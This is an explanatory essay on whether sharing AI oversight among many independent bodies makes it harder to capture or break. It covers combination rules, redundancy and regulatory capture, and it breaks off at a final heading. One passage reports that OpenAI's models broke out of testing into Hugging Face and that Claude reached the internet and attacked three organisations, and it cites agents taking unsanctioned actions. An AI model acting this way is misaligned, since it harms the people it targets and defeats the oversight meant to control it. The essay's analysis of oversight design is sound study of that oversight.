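# Does spreading AI oversight across many independent bodies make it harder to capture or break?

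## What spreading oversight means, and who oversees AI now

AI oversight is the work of examining AI systems, or the companies that develop them, on behalf of other people. Oversight bodies include government institutes, regulators, non-profit groups and commercial auditors. They test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, they read companies' safety documents, and a few of them can order changes. Anyone who designs a system of oversight has to choose between giving the whole job to one central regulator and sharing it among many independent bodies.

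The argument for having many regulators is that anyone who captures, deceives or breaks into a country's only regulator has defeated all of its oversight. The argument for a single regulator is that small bodies have less money, fewer experts and weaker security, and having more of them gives an intruder more targets. Which argument is stronger depends on the kind of failure being considered.

An oversight body is captured when it gradually comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, or of whoever holds political power, instead of its public purpose. For example, if the staff of a testing institute expect their next jobs to come from the companies whose models they test, their reports may grow gentler over five years even though nobody takes a bribe. Error can happen without any motive. Testers might ask a model in English for help with a nerve agent and report it safe when it refuses,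 without discovering that it would have answered in Portuguese. An attack is deliberate interference by an outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service breaking into the institute's network and copying an unreleased model. These problems need different remedies. A new director may end capture but will not make the testers check other languages, and honest staff with excellent tests can still leave a server unsecured.

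### Two ways of sharing the work

Suppose three bodies have to examine a new model for three dangers: help with biological weapons, skill at breaking into computers, and a tendency to evade human control. They could each check a different danger, which is called partition, or they could all check all three, which is called redundancy. Partition takes a third of the work and lets each body specialise, but if one body overlooks a problem, no other body is looking for it. With redundancy, the other two could still catch it.

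People call both arrangements decentralised, so they are easy to confuse. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six existing ways of governing AI on, among other things, their institutional resilience, meaning that they degrade gracefully under stress instead of failing all at once. In practice, this requires redundancy, diversity among institutions and resistance to single points of failure. One case is the software that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost finds structural redundancy there because courts use several rival tools, each state decides for itself whether to adopt one, and judges add a further check through case law. As a result, Rost concludes, no single failure can compromise the whole country.

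Most of that is partition, though, which contains a failure without making anyone more likely to notice it. If one state adopts a faulty tool, the damage stays there because neighbouring states make their own decisions, but officials in those states do not inspect the tool. Rost records that no body monitors these tools across states and that the states do not share data on how well they perform. Only the judges who review other judges' decisions provide a second check.

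Oversight bodies also differ in what they can do. An evaluator tests or audits and reports what it finds, while a decider can require, delay or forbid something. One organisation may be both, as with the US Food and Drug Administration, another of Rost's cases, which reviews the evidence on medical devices that use AI and can also order a recall. Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's test of accountability, which requires that someone can observe the conduct, and that a competent body can make those responsible justify it and can impose consequences. Evaluators supply the observation, but a country with many evaluators still has no way to impose consequences if no decider takes up their reports.

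"Spreading oversight" can therefore mean adding evaluators, which would produce more information about a model. It can also mean adding deciders, which would create more places where someone can stop the model or approve it, depending on how the deciders' decisions combine.

### What each body can do in late 2026

The European Union's AI Office is the closest thing to a full regulator of the most capable models. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and applies the 2024 AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build products on. Its enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor (2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Office could deal with companies only informally before then, and describes the new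 powers as three steps of increasing force.

The Office can first demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on a model. If these do not suffice, it can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* text allows this to check whether a company complies with the Act or to investigate a risk at the level of the whole Union, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests and may ask for access to the model, including its source code. Finally, under the European Commission's *Article 93* text, the Commission may request that a company comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that does not comply with such a request can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.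 A company can also offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding before it closes the matter.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may request measures to reduce a risk where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Few countries outside the EU have laws that make an evaluator's findings grounds for official action.

The EU also chose to centralise this power. Christoph points out that the Commission fines the developers of general-purpose models, whereas 27 national authorities share the enforcement of European data protection law, which has slowed it down. But centralising means that oversight of the riskiest models depends on one unit with few staff. Outside experts able to evaluate those models are even scarcer. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 supervisory staff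 by 2030.

The first real case arose in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings as of 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, and a spokesperson's statement that the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all, because it exempts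 research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Four months after gaining some of the strongest powers in the field, the AI Office has used only the first and mildest of them, the request for information, in its most prominent case.

The United States, where most of the leading developers are, has a national testing centre with no power to issue orders. It is a small division of the Commerce Department, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News and dated 8 November, reported that the centre had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned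 after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking about this in August.

Some of CAISSI's work still comes out through partners. In October the data company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark for judging the chemical risks of AI models, through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to two presidential appointees there. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August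 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Other offices hold whatever federal power exists over model releases, for example through export controls.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and a longer public record, but it too is an evaluator. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), the institute tests what frontier models can do, attacks their safeguards, and runs human uplift tests, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. In July 2026 it published an account of nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Oversight exists to produce findings like this, but the institute has no statutory mandate, tests the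 models that companies choose to submit, and cannot compel a developer to change one.

American states can make law where the federal government has not, and California has done so for the largest models. Its Senate Bill 53 of 2025 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and sets duties concerning catastrophic risks and serious safety incidents. As enacted, it lets the state's attorney general seek penalties in court. California is therefore a limited kind of decider, and it has no testing institute like Britain's.

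The remaining overseers are private evaluators. Two of them, METR and Apollo Research, specialise in dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour, and test frontier models before release under voluntary arrangements with the developers. Schwab and colleagues cite evaluators' complaints that access is inconsistent and that they get days, not weeks, for testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that claims about the safety of AI systems still rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by outside testers they select. METR can reach one decision-maker without going through a developer, because it holds a contract to help the EU AI Office with methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

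### Measuring without the power to act

Schwab and colleagues examined what governments outside the two leading AI powers have enacted. They covered nineteen national jurisdictions, including Australia, Brazil, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, as well as the EU. None hosts a frontier developer, so each has to govern models that companies build elsewhere. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They accepted only authoritative texts, not summaries or news reports. They used AI tools to help with extraction and some translation.

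The researchers used an eight-step test to select documents that concerned general-purpose AI, which left 101. From these they took every provision on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a result. One or more outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

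The documents name 144 bodies with some part in governing AI. Nine are labelled dedicated AI regulators, but five of those, the British, Canadian, German, Indian and Australian institutes, have no enforcement powers. When Schwab and colleagues widened the search to every safety or evaluation institute in the documents, they found such a body in eleven jurisdictions. Of these eleven bodies, only the EU AI Office can act on what it finds, and no document gives any of them, including the AI Office, the job of watching for breaches of the prohibitions.

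The paper's figures on testing show a similar pattern. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions on evaluation, 136 in all, but only six of these provisions are in binding law. Two of the six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea, though the paper's abstract counts only the EU one. Ninety of the 136 let the party being evaluated do the evaluation. Most provisions that call for a test also don't define what counts as failing it.

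About 48 per cent of the 144 bodies have some power to enforce. But these are mostly older institutions, such as financial supervisors and data protection authorities, and their powers cover the firms they already supervised. That includes a bank that uses a chatbot, for example, but not the laboratory that trained the chatbot. Of the 97 provisions that Schwab and colleagues found in rules for a single sector, four apply a test to the general-purpose model itself, and none of those four is enforceable.

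These numbers call for some care. The study covers twenty jurisdictions chosen for variety, not at random. It leaves out the United States and China, defence and national security, and voluntary promises by companies. It records the powers each body has on paper, not its staff or budget. Its categories are also based partly on the EU's own law, which helps explain why the EU fills them best.

Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, yet an expert whom the researchers interviewed said that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores its central bank's guidance risks its licence. Some governments can therefore put more pressure on companies than their binding laws suggest. But this pressure works on companies that want a licence or a government contract, and a foreign developer may want neither.

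Together with the American case, this shows that evaluation is already spread across many bodies, but the power to act on it is not. Governments on several continents have institutes that can test a model, and private groups also test the same companies' models. If the British institute missed a danger, METR or an institute elsewhere might find it. But if the AI Office were unwilling to act, none of the other ten institutes in the study could order the developer to do anything. A proposal for "more independent evaluators" would add to the part of oversight that is already the most widely spread. It may still be a good proposal, since extra tests can catch extra errors, but it does little about an authority that has the findings and chooses not to use them.

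### Elections as a comparison

Countries were choosing between central and scattered control of elections long before they had AI to oversee. An organisation that runs elections in a country or district is called an election management body, and the United States has about 10,000 of them. Its Constitution leaves state legislatures to run congressional elections unless Congress steps in. The states hand most of the work to counties or, in New England, Michigan and Wisconsin, to cities and towns.

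These local offices hire poll workers, maintain the voting equipment and count the ballots under their own state's law. Los Angeles County serves more than five million registered voters, while a small Wisconsin town may have a few hundred and a part-time clerk. Many of the officials in charge are elected, often under a party label. The federal Election Assistance Commission distributes grants and writes voluntary standards for voting machines, but it cannot tell a county how to run its polls. Its limited authority is much like that of an AI safety institute.

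Canada, India and Australia are federations too, yet each gives its national elections to one national body. The House of Commons appoints the chief electoral officer who heads Elections Canada. India's constitution puts elections to parliament and the state assemblies under the Election Commission. In 2024 the commission ran an election with almost a billion people on the rolls, largely with staff on loan from other parts of government. The Australian Electoral Commission keeps the federal roll and runs federal elections, while the states have their own commissions for state elections. Canadian and Australian polling staff still count ballots locally, much as American ones do, but they answer to one organisation and follow one set of procedures.

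That contrast is useful for thinking about AI because both arrangements have done much the same job in established democracies for decades. Many people have also had reason to interfere with them. Governing parties want to keep their seats, losing candidates may want to discredit the count, and foreign states have tried to break into the computers. Errors can be detected because officials can recount paper ballots and researchers can compare counties. AI oversight has no such record. The British and American institutes date only from 2023, and it is hard to say how often an evaluator has wrongly cleared a model, since there is usually no equivalent of paper ballots to recount.

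The main difference is that American election administration partitions the count among several thousand offices, each handling its own votes, whereas many evaluators may examine the same AI model. If a town clerk in Wisconsin miscounts, the clerk in the next town will not discover the error by counting different ballots. Recounts and audits add some redundancy, but they come from within the same state's system, not from the thousands of other offices. A second check is easier to arrange for AI. If one evaluator misses a model's ability to design a pathogen, another with access to the same model can still find it.

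Oversight failures are harder to contain with AI, however. A corrupt or careless county office can spoil only its own county's count, which matters nationally only when the race is close. A developer can release one model worldwide on the same day, so a mistaken verdict of "safe" can affect users everywhere. Market borders are the closest equivalent to county lines, since the EU can have a model withdrawn from sale in Europe while people elsewhere go on using it. Election evidence is therefore useful mainly for judging how well small local offices and large national ones withstand pressure, mistakes and intruders. Fields such as auditing and bank supervision, where several examiners sometimes look at the same firm, provide better evidence of how often a second examiner catches what another missed.

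## How several verdicts become one decision

When a second examiner catches a danger that the first one missed, the model may still go on sale. That depends on the combination rule, which turns several verdicts into one decision. Without knowing that rule, we can't tell much from the number of bodies about how hard the system is to capture or break.

Suppose that five bodies test a dangerous model, that each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing it, and that their mistakes are independent, so an error by one makes an error by another no more likely. A single regulator of the same quality would let the model through 20 per cent of the time. With five bodies, the chance can range from 0.03 to 67 per cent, depending on how their verdicts are combined.

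If any one body can veto the release, the model gets out only when all five miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 0.03 per cent. Under majority rule, three wrong passes are enough, and the probability rises to 5.8 per cent. If the company needs only one approval and can find the laxest body, the model stays off the market only when all five catch the danger. That happens 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33 per cent, of the time, so the company gets its approval the other 67 per cent of the time.

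One formula covers all three rules. If there are n bodies, at least k of them must approve, and each approves with probability p, then the chance of release is

P = Σ C(n, j) × p<sup>j</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>n − j</sup>, summed from j = k to j = n.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j bodies out of n, so each term is the chance that exactly j bodies approve. For majority rule, the sum is 10 × 0.2<sup>3</sup> × 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.2<sup>4</sup> × 0.8 + 0.2<sup>5</sup> = 0.058.

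Bodies can also object to a safe model. If each does so 10 per cent of the time, p is 0.9 for a safe model, and the same formula gives the chance that it is released. The table compares the two errors.

| Approvals needed | Dangerous model released | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Single regulator | 20% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 (company finds the laxest body) | 67% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.05% |
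| 3 of 5 (majority) | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 (any body can veto) | 0.03% | 41% |

Each extra approval required makes it less likely that a dangerous model is released and more likely that a safe one is blocked. Requiring a majority, or four approvals out of five, makes both errors rarer than they are with a single regulator. If any body can veto, a dangerous model is almost never released, but a safe one is blocked four times as often as with a single regulator. When one approval is enough, adding bodies makes a dangerous release more likely, and with ten bodies a dangerous model gets through 89 per cent of the time.

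The 67 per cent figure assumes that the company can keep asking until a body says yes, or knows in advance which one will. If the company picks one body blindly and has to accept its verdict, the figure falls back to 20 per cent. With two attempts, it is 36 per cent. The danger therefore comes from the company's ability to search for a body that will say yes. Estimating how well companies can do this in practice requires evidence on auditors.

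### Choosing a rule

The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this choice for organisations that approve investment projects. Their 1988 paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, showed that the best number of approvals depends on how accurate the members are and on a ratio, β. For AI models, the numerator of β is the share of models that are dangerous times the harm from releasing one, and the denominator is the share that are safe times the loss from blocking one.

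With the error rates above, a majority of the five is best when β is between about 0.04 and 1.4. Requiring four approvals is best between 1.4 and about 51, and giving every body a veto is best only above that. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, β exceeds 51 only when releasing a dangerous model does at least 5,000 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. The harm might be that large for a model that helped someone start a pandemic, but not for one that helped with credit card fraud. Less harm is needed to justify vetoes if a company can correct a blocked model and resubmit it, because a wrongful veto then costs some months of sales rather than the whole product.

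With only two reviewers, the decision rule has to settle only what happens when they disagree. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, pointed out that if a project would go ahead on a split verdict, nobody gains by sending a project the first reviewer has approved to the second. A government that orders a second test of a model it would release whatever the result may learn something, but the test does not make the release safer.

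Rules can also be nested. Suppose two countries have two evaluators each, and a model can launch worldwide if both evaluators in either country approve it. If each evaluator approves with probability p, the 1985 paper's formula gives the chance of launch as 1 − (1 − p<sup>2</sup>)<sup>2</sup>. A dangerous model then gets through 7.8 per cent of the time and a safe one is blocked 3.6 per cent of the time, both lower than with a single regulator. Sah and Stiglitz proved that enough layers of this kind would eliminate error, provided each reviewer does better than chance, and that the only obstacle is the cost of reviewing.

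No law sets a rule for combining different bodies' verdicts on the most capable AI models. The EU's AI Office in effect has a veto, but only for the European market, and private evaluators have no vote. If four evaluators pass a model and a fifth finds that it can help design a pathogen, the company, or another decision-maker who reads the fifth report, chooses how much weight to give it. Publishing the report brings the system closer to giving each evaluator a veto, because any decision-maker can then act on it.

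### Dividing the companies instead

Under partition, each company gets only one verdict, so the arithmetic is different. Suppose each of the five bodies oversees a fifth of the companies and has a 20 per cent chance of being a bad overseer, perhaps because the industry has captured it or because its tests are useless. On average, 20 per cent of companies will have a bad overseer, the same as under a single regulator with a 20 per cent chance of being bad.

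A single regulator fails everyone or no one, whereas several bodies can fail separately. If each of five bodies independently has a 20 per cent chance of being bad, there is a 41 per cent chance that exactly one is bad. The chance that all five are bad is only 0.03 per cent, but the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67 per cent.

Sah and Stiglitz found the same pattern in how organisations choose their managers. An organisation is more likely to end up with managers who are all competent or all incompetent if one person at the top picks every successor than if each manager picks their own. They concluded that a society that dislikes risk should prefer the second arrangement if the two perform equally well on average.

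Dividing the work among many independent bodies suits harms that add up, such as miscounted votes. Suppose a bad election office miscounts one ballot in a hundred. If a single national office has a 20 per cent chance of being bad, then one election in five has a 1 per cent error across the whole country, enough to overturn a close result. With 10,000 offices of equal size and the same 20 per cent chance each, about 2,000 will be bad at every election, and the national error will be very close to 0.2 per cent every time, which the country can usually tolerate.

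Partial failure is harder to tolerate when one failure is enough to cause the whole harm. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, good oversight at four-fifths of companies does little to reduce the harm. Partition adds no risk as long as only one company has a dangerous model, since the chance that this company has a bad overseer is 20 per cent either way. But if companies in two of the five groups have one, the chance that at least one dangerous model escapes proper scrutiny rises to 36 per cent, and if companies in all five groups do, it rises to 67 per cent. With a single regulator, it would stay at 20 per cent. Partition is therefore riskiest when several developers reach a dangerous ability at about the same time.

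A little overlap between the bodies solves much of this problem. If each body examines its own fifth of the companies and one neighbour's fifth, with a veto over both, the work doubles, but the chance that at least one group of companies has no good examiner falls from 67 to 16 per cent. That is lower than the chance with a single regulator.

### Duplication as a source of reliability

The case for duplication in government goes back to the political scientist Martin Landau, who opened *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) with an account of an emergency landing. The rudder of his plane had malfunctioned, and the pilot had compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau explained that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system".

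Administrators of the time saw overlap between agencies as waste. Landau answered that an organisation with no overlap works only if every unit works. In passages quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), Landau relied on a proof by the mathematician John von Neumann that reliable systems can be built from unreliable parts. Each extra unit adds a fixed cost but divides the chance of failure by a constant factor. In the example of the five bodies with a veto, each new body divides that chance by five.

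Jonathan Bendor, one of Landau's students, explained the principle with car brakes in *Parallel Systems* (1985), in a passage quoted by the website Farnam Street. Suppose a car has independent brake circuits, any one of which can stop it, and each has a one in ten chance of failing. Two circuits will both fail one time in a hundred, and three will all fail one time in a thousand. The legal scholar Michael Doran writes in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011) that Bendor also argued redundancy can help even if the parts are not completely independent, although it helps less if they tend to fail together.

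Brakes with several circuits work as long as one circuit does. Oversight bodies provide the same kind of backup only if any one of them can stop a release. If one approval is enough, a single failed body can let a bad release through, just as one worker on a production line can ruin the product. Each added body then makes failure more likely. In Acquisition Talk's example, a process with 100 steps, each 99 per cent reliable, succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. Landau's argument therefore supports having many evaluators if each has a veto, but counts against having many if a company can choose which one to seek approval from.

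*Redundancy in Public Transit* (1980), the research behind Bendor's book, compared public transport in three American regions. In the San Francisco Bay Area, separate agencies ran buses and trains over some of the same routes. The bus agency had two long strikes, and the rail district had mechanical trouble and labour disputes. Because the two were almost completely independent, the combined system was more reliable than either one alone.

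Washington put buses and trains under one agency. It ran more reliably than Bendor expected, largely because its engineers had chosen a conservative design. But its managers were preoccupied with finishing the railway and neglected bus passengers for several years. Bendor found no clear evidence that the merger itself had saved money, though cutting bus routes that ran alongside the railway saved several million dollars a year.

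Two agencies in Minneapolis-St. Paul proposed competing transit plans. The rivalry turned personal, but it also gave the state legislature a real choice and time to consider it, and led to a final design that neither agency had thought of at the start.

Three regions are too few to settle the question, and Washington shows that a well-designed monopoly can do well. The Bay Area faced a harder test in 1989, when an earthquake closed the Bay Bridge and many commuters switched to the rail tunnel under the bay, as Access Magazine's *Redundancy* describes. They could switch because the tunnel had a great deal of unused capacity. Likewise, an evaluator whose staff are fully booked would be a poor substitute for one that has failed.

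The comparison with Bay Area transport is also limited because an AI company choosing between evaluators may prefer the one with the least effective tests. Choice made the Bay Area's transport more reliable because the people choosing were the people it served, and a commuter who takes the train during a bus strike wants the train to work.

Regulators can also fail in two ways, whereas a bus mostly fails by not arriving. A space agency can launch an unsafe shuttle or ground a safe one. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993), Heimann reworked Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle in 1986. He extended the work to the US Food and Drug Administration in *Acceptable Risks* (1997). Politicians expect such agencies to prevent every major accident without holding up important advances. Adding reviewers with a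 veto helps prevent accidents but makes delays worse, as the last row of the table showed.

Much of the overlap in real governments has no such reasoning behind it. More than a dozen American agencies share responsibility for food safety. Doran attributes this kind of overlap to congressional committees whose jurisdictions overlap and who each create and protect their own programmes. Committees that create programmes this way don't have to decide what should happen when two agencies disagree.

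### Leaving the work to the others

Unlike a car's brake circuits, agencies may make less effort when they have a backup. This is the main objection to Landau's arithmetic, and *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models it. In the model, a political leader decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies, whose aims may differ from the leader's, choose how much effort to make. Under some conditions several agencies do worse than one, because each relies on the others.

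A simplified version with the five veto-holding bodies shows how this can happen. Each body chooses between a thorough test, which catches the danger 80 per cent of the time, and a cursory one, which never catches it. All five benefit equally if any of them catches it. A thorough test costs half of what a body working alone would expect to gain from it, so that body would run the test, leaving a 20 per cent chance of missing the danger.

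When there are four other bodies, a body's thorough test makes a difference only if all four miss the danger, and it is worth its cost only if the chance of that is at least a half. If all five reason this way, each runs the test just often enough to keep that chance at a half. Each then misses the danger about 84 per cent of the time, since 0.84<sup>4</sup> is roughly 0.5. All five miss it about 42 per cent of the time (0.84<sup>5</sup>), twice as often as a single body would. If the test cost only a tenth of the expected gain, all five would miss the danger about 6 per cent of the time, less often than a single body would.

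According to Doran's summary, Ting also found that redundancy made the whole system more reliable only when the effort required few resources from each agency and each agency's chance of success was moderate. Testing a frontier AI model properly takes scarce experts and a lot of computing, so the first condition may well not hold.

The agencies' aims matter as well. Ting found that redundancy can help a leader whose aims differ from the agencies', but helps less if even one agency largely shares the leader's aims. A government that fully trusts its testing institute therefore has less to gain from adding others than one that suspects all its institutes of being too close to the industry. Redundancy can also be unnecessary if the leader can take the job away from an agency that performs badly.

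The same problem can affect the people who supervise an agency. *Multiple Principals and Outside Information in Bureaucratic Policy Making* (Gailmard, 2002) models several political masters who can each audit the same agency, and finds that they may audit less than would be best for them jointly. The shortfall grows as they care more about oversight and as their auditing methods improve. Better tests for AI models would not by themselves stop evaluators from relying on one another.

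How much carelessness a group can tolerate also depends on the combination rule. If each of the five bodies has a veto, every body's miss rate would have to rise from 20 to 72 per cent before the group did no better than one careful regulator. Under majority rule, a rise to 33 per cent would be enough.

People do not always behave as these models predict. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) similarly warned that adding guards at nuclear plants could reduce security, partly because each guard might leave the watching to others. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated the three ways Sagan thought extra guards could backfire and found support for two. But Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that adding guards would bring no substantial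 benefit.

The simplified example also leaves out credit and blame, since its five bodies care only whether somebody catches the danger. If each body has to publish its own result for every model, one that skips the thorough test risks embarrassment when another finds what it missed. That risk gives each body a reason to run the test even when four others are testing the same model.

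## Influence by the companies being overseen

An overseer may miss a danger because it relies on others to do the work, or because the company has persuaded it to be lenient. Companies can influence overseers in several ways, only some of which become harder when there are more overseers.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy specialists which of these ways of influencing policy mattered. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

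Interviewees named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials think about and how, in 15 of the 17 interviews. For example, a company might argue that regulation would let China take the lead, or publish its own safety policy early so that lawmakers treat it as the starting point. Interviewees named direct lobbying, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 per cent of them.

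Influence through academics came up in ten interviews. Companies pay for research centres and supply the computing power that universities need to study large models. They can support researchers who already agree with them, without having to change anyone's mind. Control of information came up in nine interviews. Outsiders know little about how a company trained a model unless the company tells them. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with AI companies over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

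Status came up in seven interviews. Some officials defer to the people who build AI systems, and some like to be seen with famous executives. This influence can work without payment or threats, because the official comes to see the problem as the company does.

Some interviewees thought that people moving between government and industry jobs was not yet a serious problem. Others expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret, because the people who had written them would be in demand. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. The Act's rules on general-purpose models are now enforceable, so anyone can test the prediction by tracking where the AI Office's first staff go next.

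De Chiara and Schwarz (2020), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show that a firm may prefer promising a regulator a lucrative job to paying a bribe. The bribe has to stay hidden, but officials still in their posts can see that a lenient colleague was given a good job.

Most of the interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak regulation or none at all, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, which is the kind of capture the classic economic theory describes. The counts measure how often interviewees mentioned a channel of influence, not how effective it was, and the interviewer had shown them a list of channels beforehand. The interviews were also about making policy, at a time when no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Evaluators probably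 depend on companies for information even more than lawmakers do, because they can't start work without access to a model.

Whether many overseers are harder to capture than one depends largely on whether a company has to influence each separately. It has to meet each body's director separately, and it can hire only one person at a time. But it can hide a worrying test result from every evaluator at once, and all of them can pick up a definition of danger that favours the company from the same papers and conferences. Of the six channels of influence that the interviewees named most often, only lobbying clearly has to be repeated for each body.

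### Why divided regulators can be harder to bribe

The main economic argument for dividing regulators concerns deals that a company makes with one regulator at a time. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) assumes that regulators look after their own interests, and shows that splitting tasks and information among them can still protect the public. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2000) explains the reasoning in words.

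A firm can know more about itself than the government does. An electricity supplier with low costs, for example, might claim that they are high so that it can charge more. If the government appoints a regulator to find out, a regulator who discovers the truth can keep quiet in return for a share of the firm's extra profit. To prevent this, the government has to make an honest report worth at least as much to the regulator as the firm's bribe. This becomes more expensive as the firm gains more from its secret.

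In a simplified example, two regulators examine different parts of a company that has two faults to hide. Hiding both is worth 100 to the company. If either becomes known, hiding the other is worth only 20, because most of the damage to sales has already happened. A single regulator who found both faults could demand up to 100 for silence, so the government would have to offer 100 for an honest report.

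With two regulators, each finds one fault and does not know whether the other has already reported theirs. The company will pay 20 for a regulator's silence either way, but no more than that if the other fault is already public. A regulator who wants to be sure of a deal therefore asks for 20, so the government can get two honest reports for 20 each, or 40 in total.

The saving arises because one regulator's honesty makes the other's silence less valuable. Laffont points out that neither regulator considers this effect, and that the government can exploit their lack of coordination.

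The result depends on several assumptions. Laffont and Martimort require the regulators to make only "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever it has to hide. In the example, a regulator willing to gamble might ask for 80, the value of hiding the second fault if the first is still secret. A reward of 20 would then be too small. Each regulator must also be unable to see what the others have found. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, call the barriers between regulators "Chinese walls".

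Laffont thought the major weakness of such arguments was the assumption that regulators would not collude. If the two in the example coordinated perfectly, they could demand 100 between them, as a single regulator would. Laffont expected real collusion to be less than perfect, because people who keep secrets from one another struggle to agree on a bargain, but a government would still have to pay to prevent it. He also warned against having regulators supervise each other, since each can then overlook the other's misconduct in return for the same favour.

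Finally, the government has to respond to the threat of bribery by adjusting what it pays for honest reports. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny reached the opposite conclusion in 1993 with a model that had no such response. In it, several officials with power over the same firm each demanded a bribe without regard to the others, and bribery became excessive. Hiriart and colleagues object that this model takes the sum at stake as given and ignores what governments can do to limit it. Their objection is fair where a government is actively trying to prevent capture, but elsewhere dividing the regulators may only increase the number of people to bribe.

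Hiriart and colleagues studied another way of dividing the work, in which one body inspects a firm's precautions and another investigates after an accident. A firm can bribe a single body that does both jobs more cheaply, because it can spread the bribes over a long relationship. When the jobs are separate, the firm and the inspector both know that someone else may later uncover the negligence and the deal. Canada's Department of Transport set aviation safety standards, licensed airlines and investigated crashes until concern about its independence led the government to create a separate safety board to investigate them. The equivalent for AI would be to have incidents investigated by people who had no part in clearing the model.

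### What it costs to win over several bodies

Another argument for having many bodies is that a company would have to win over more of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a lenient verdict is worth 100 to a company and that winning over one body costs 30 in gifts, jobs or lobbyists' time. If every body has a veto, the company must win over all of them, which is worthwhile with three bodies, at 90, but not with four, at 120. If five bodies decide by majority, it needs only three, so winning them over is still worthwhile. If one approval is enough, it spends 30 however many bodies there are.

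This assumes that the fourth body costs as much to win over as the first. But a government might create four bodies by dividing the budget of one. If each has a quarter of the staff and costs a quarter as much to win over, the cost is 7.5 for each body and 30 for all four, the same as for the original body. If the small bodies are weaker still, perhaps because none can afford a lawyer or its own computing power, splitting the regulator makes it cheaper to capture.

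A company that improperly approaches more bodies runs a greater risk of exposure, even if each body has a small budget. If each approach has an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming public, a company that approaches four bodies has a 34 per cent chance of being exposed. This risk helps to deter bribes and threats, but does little to prevent influence through research grants and conferences, which companies are happy to advertise.

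### Whether smaller bodies are easier to capture

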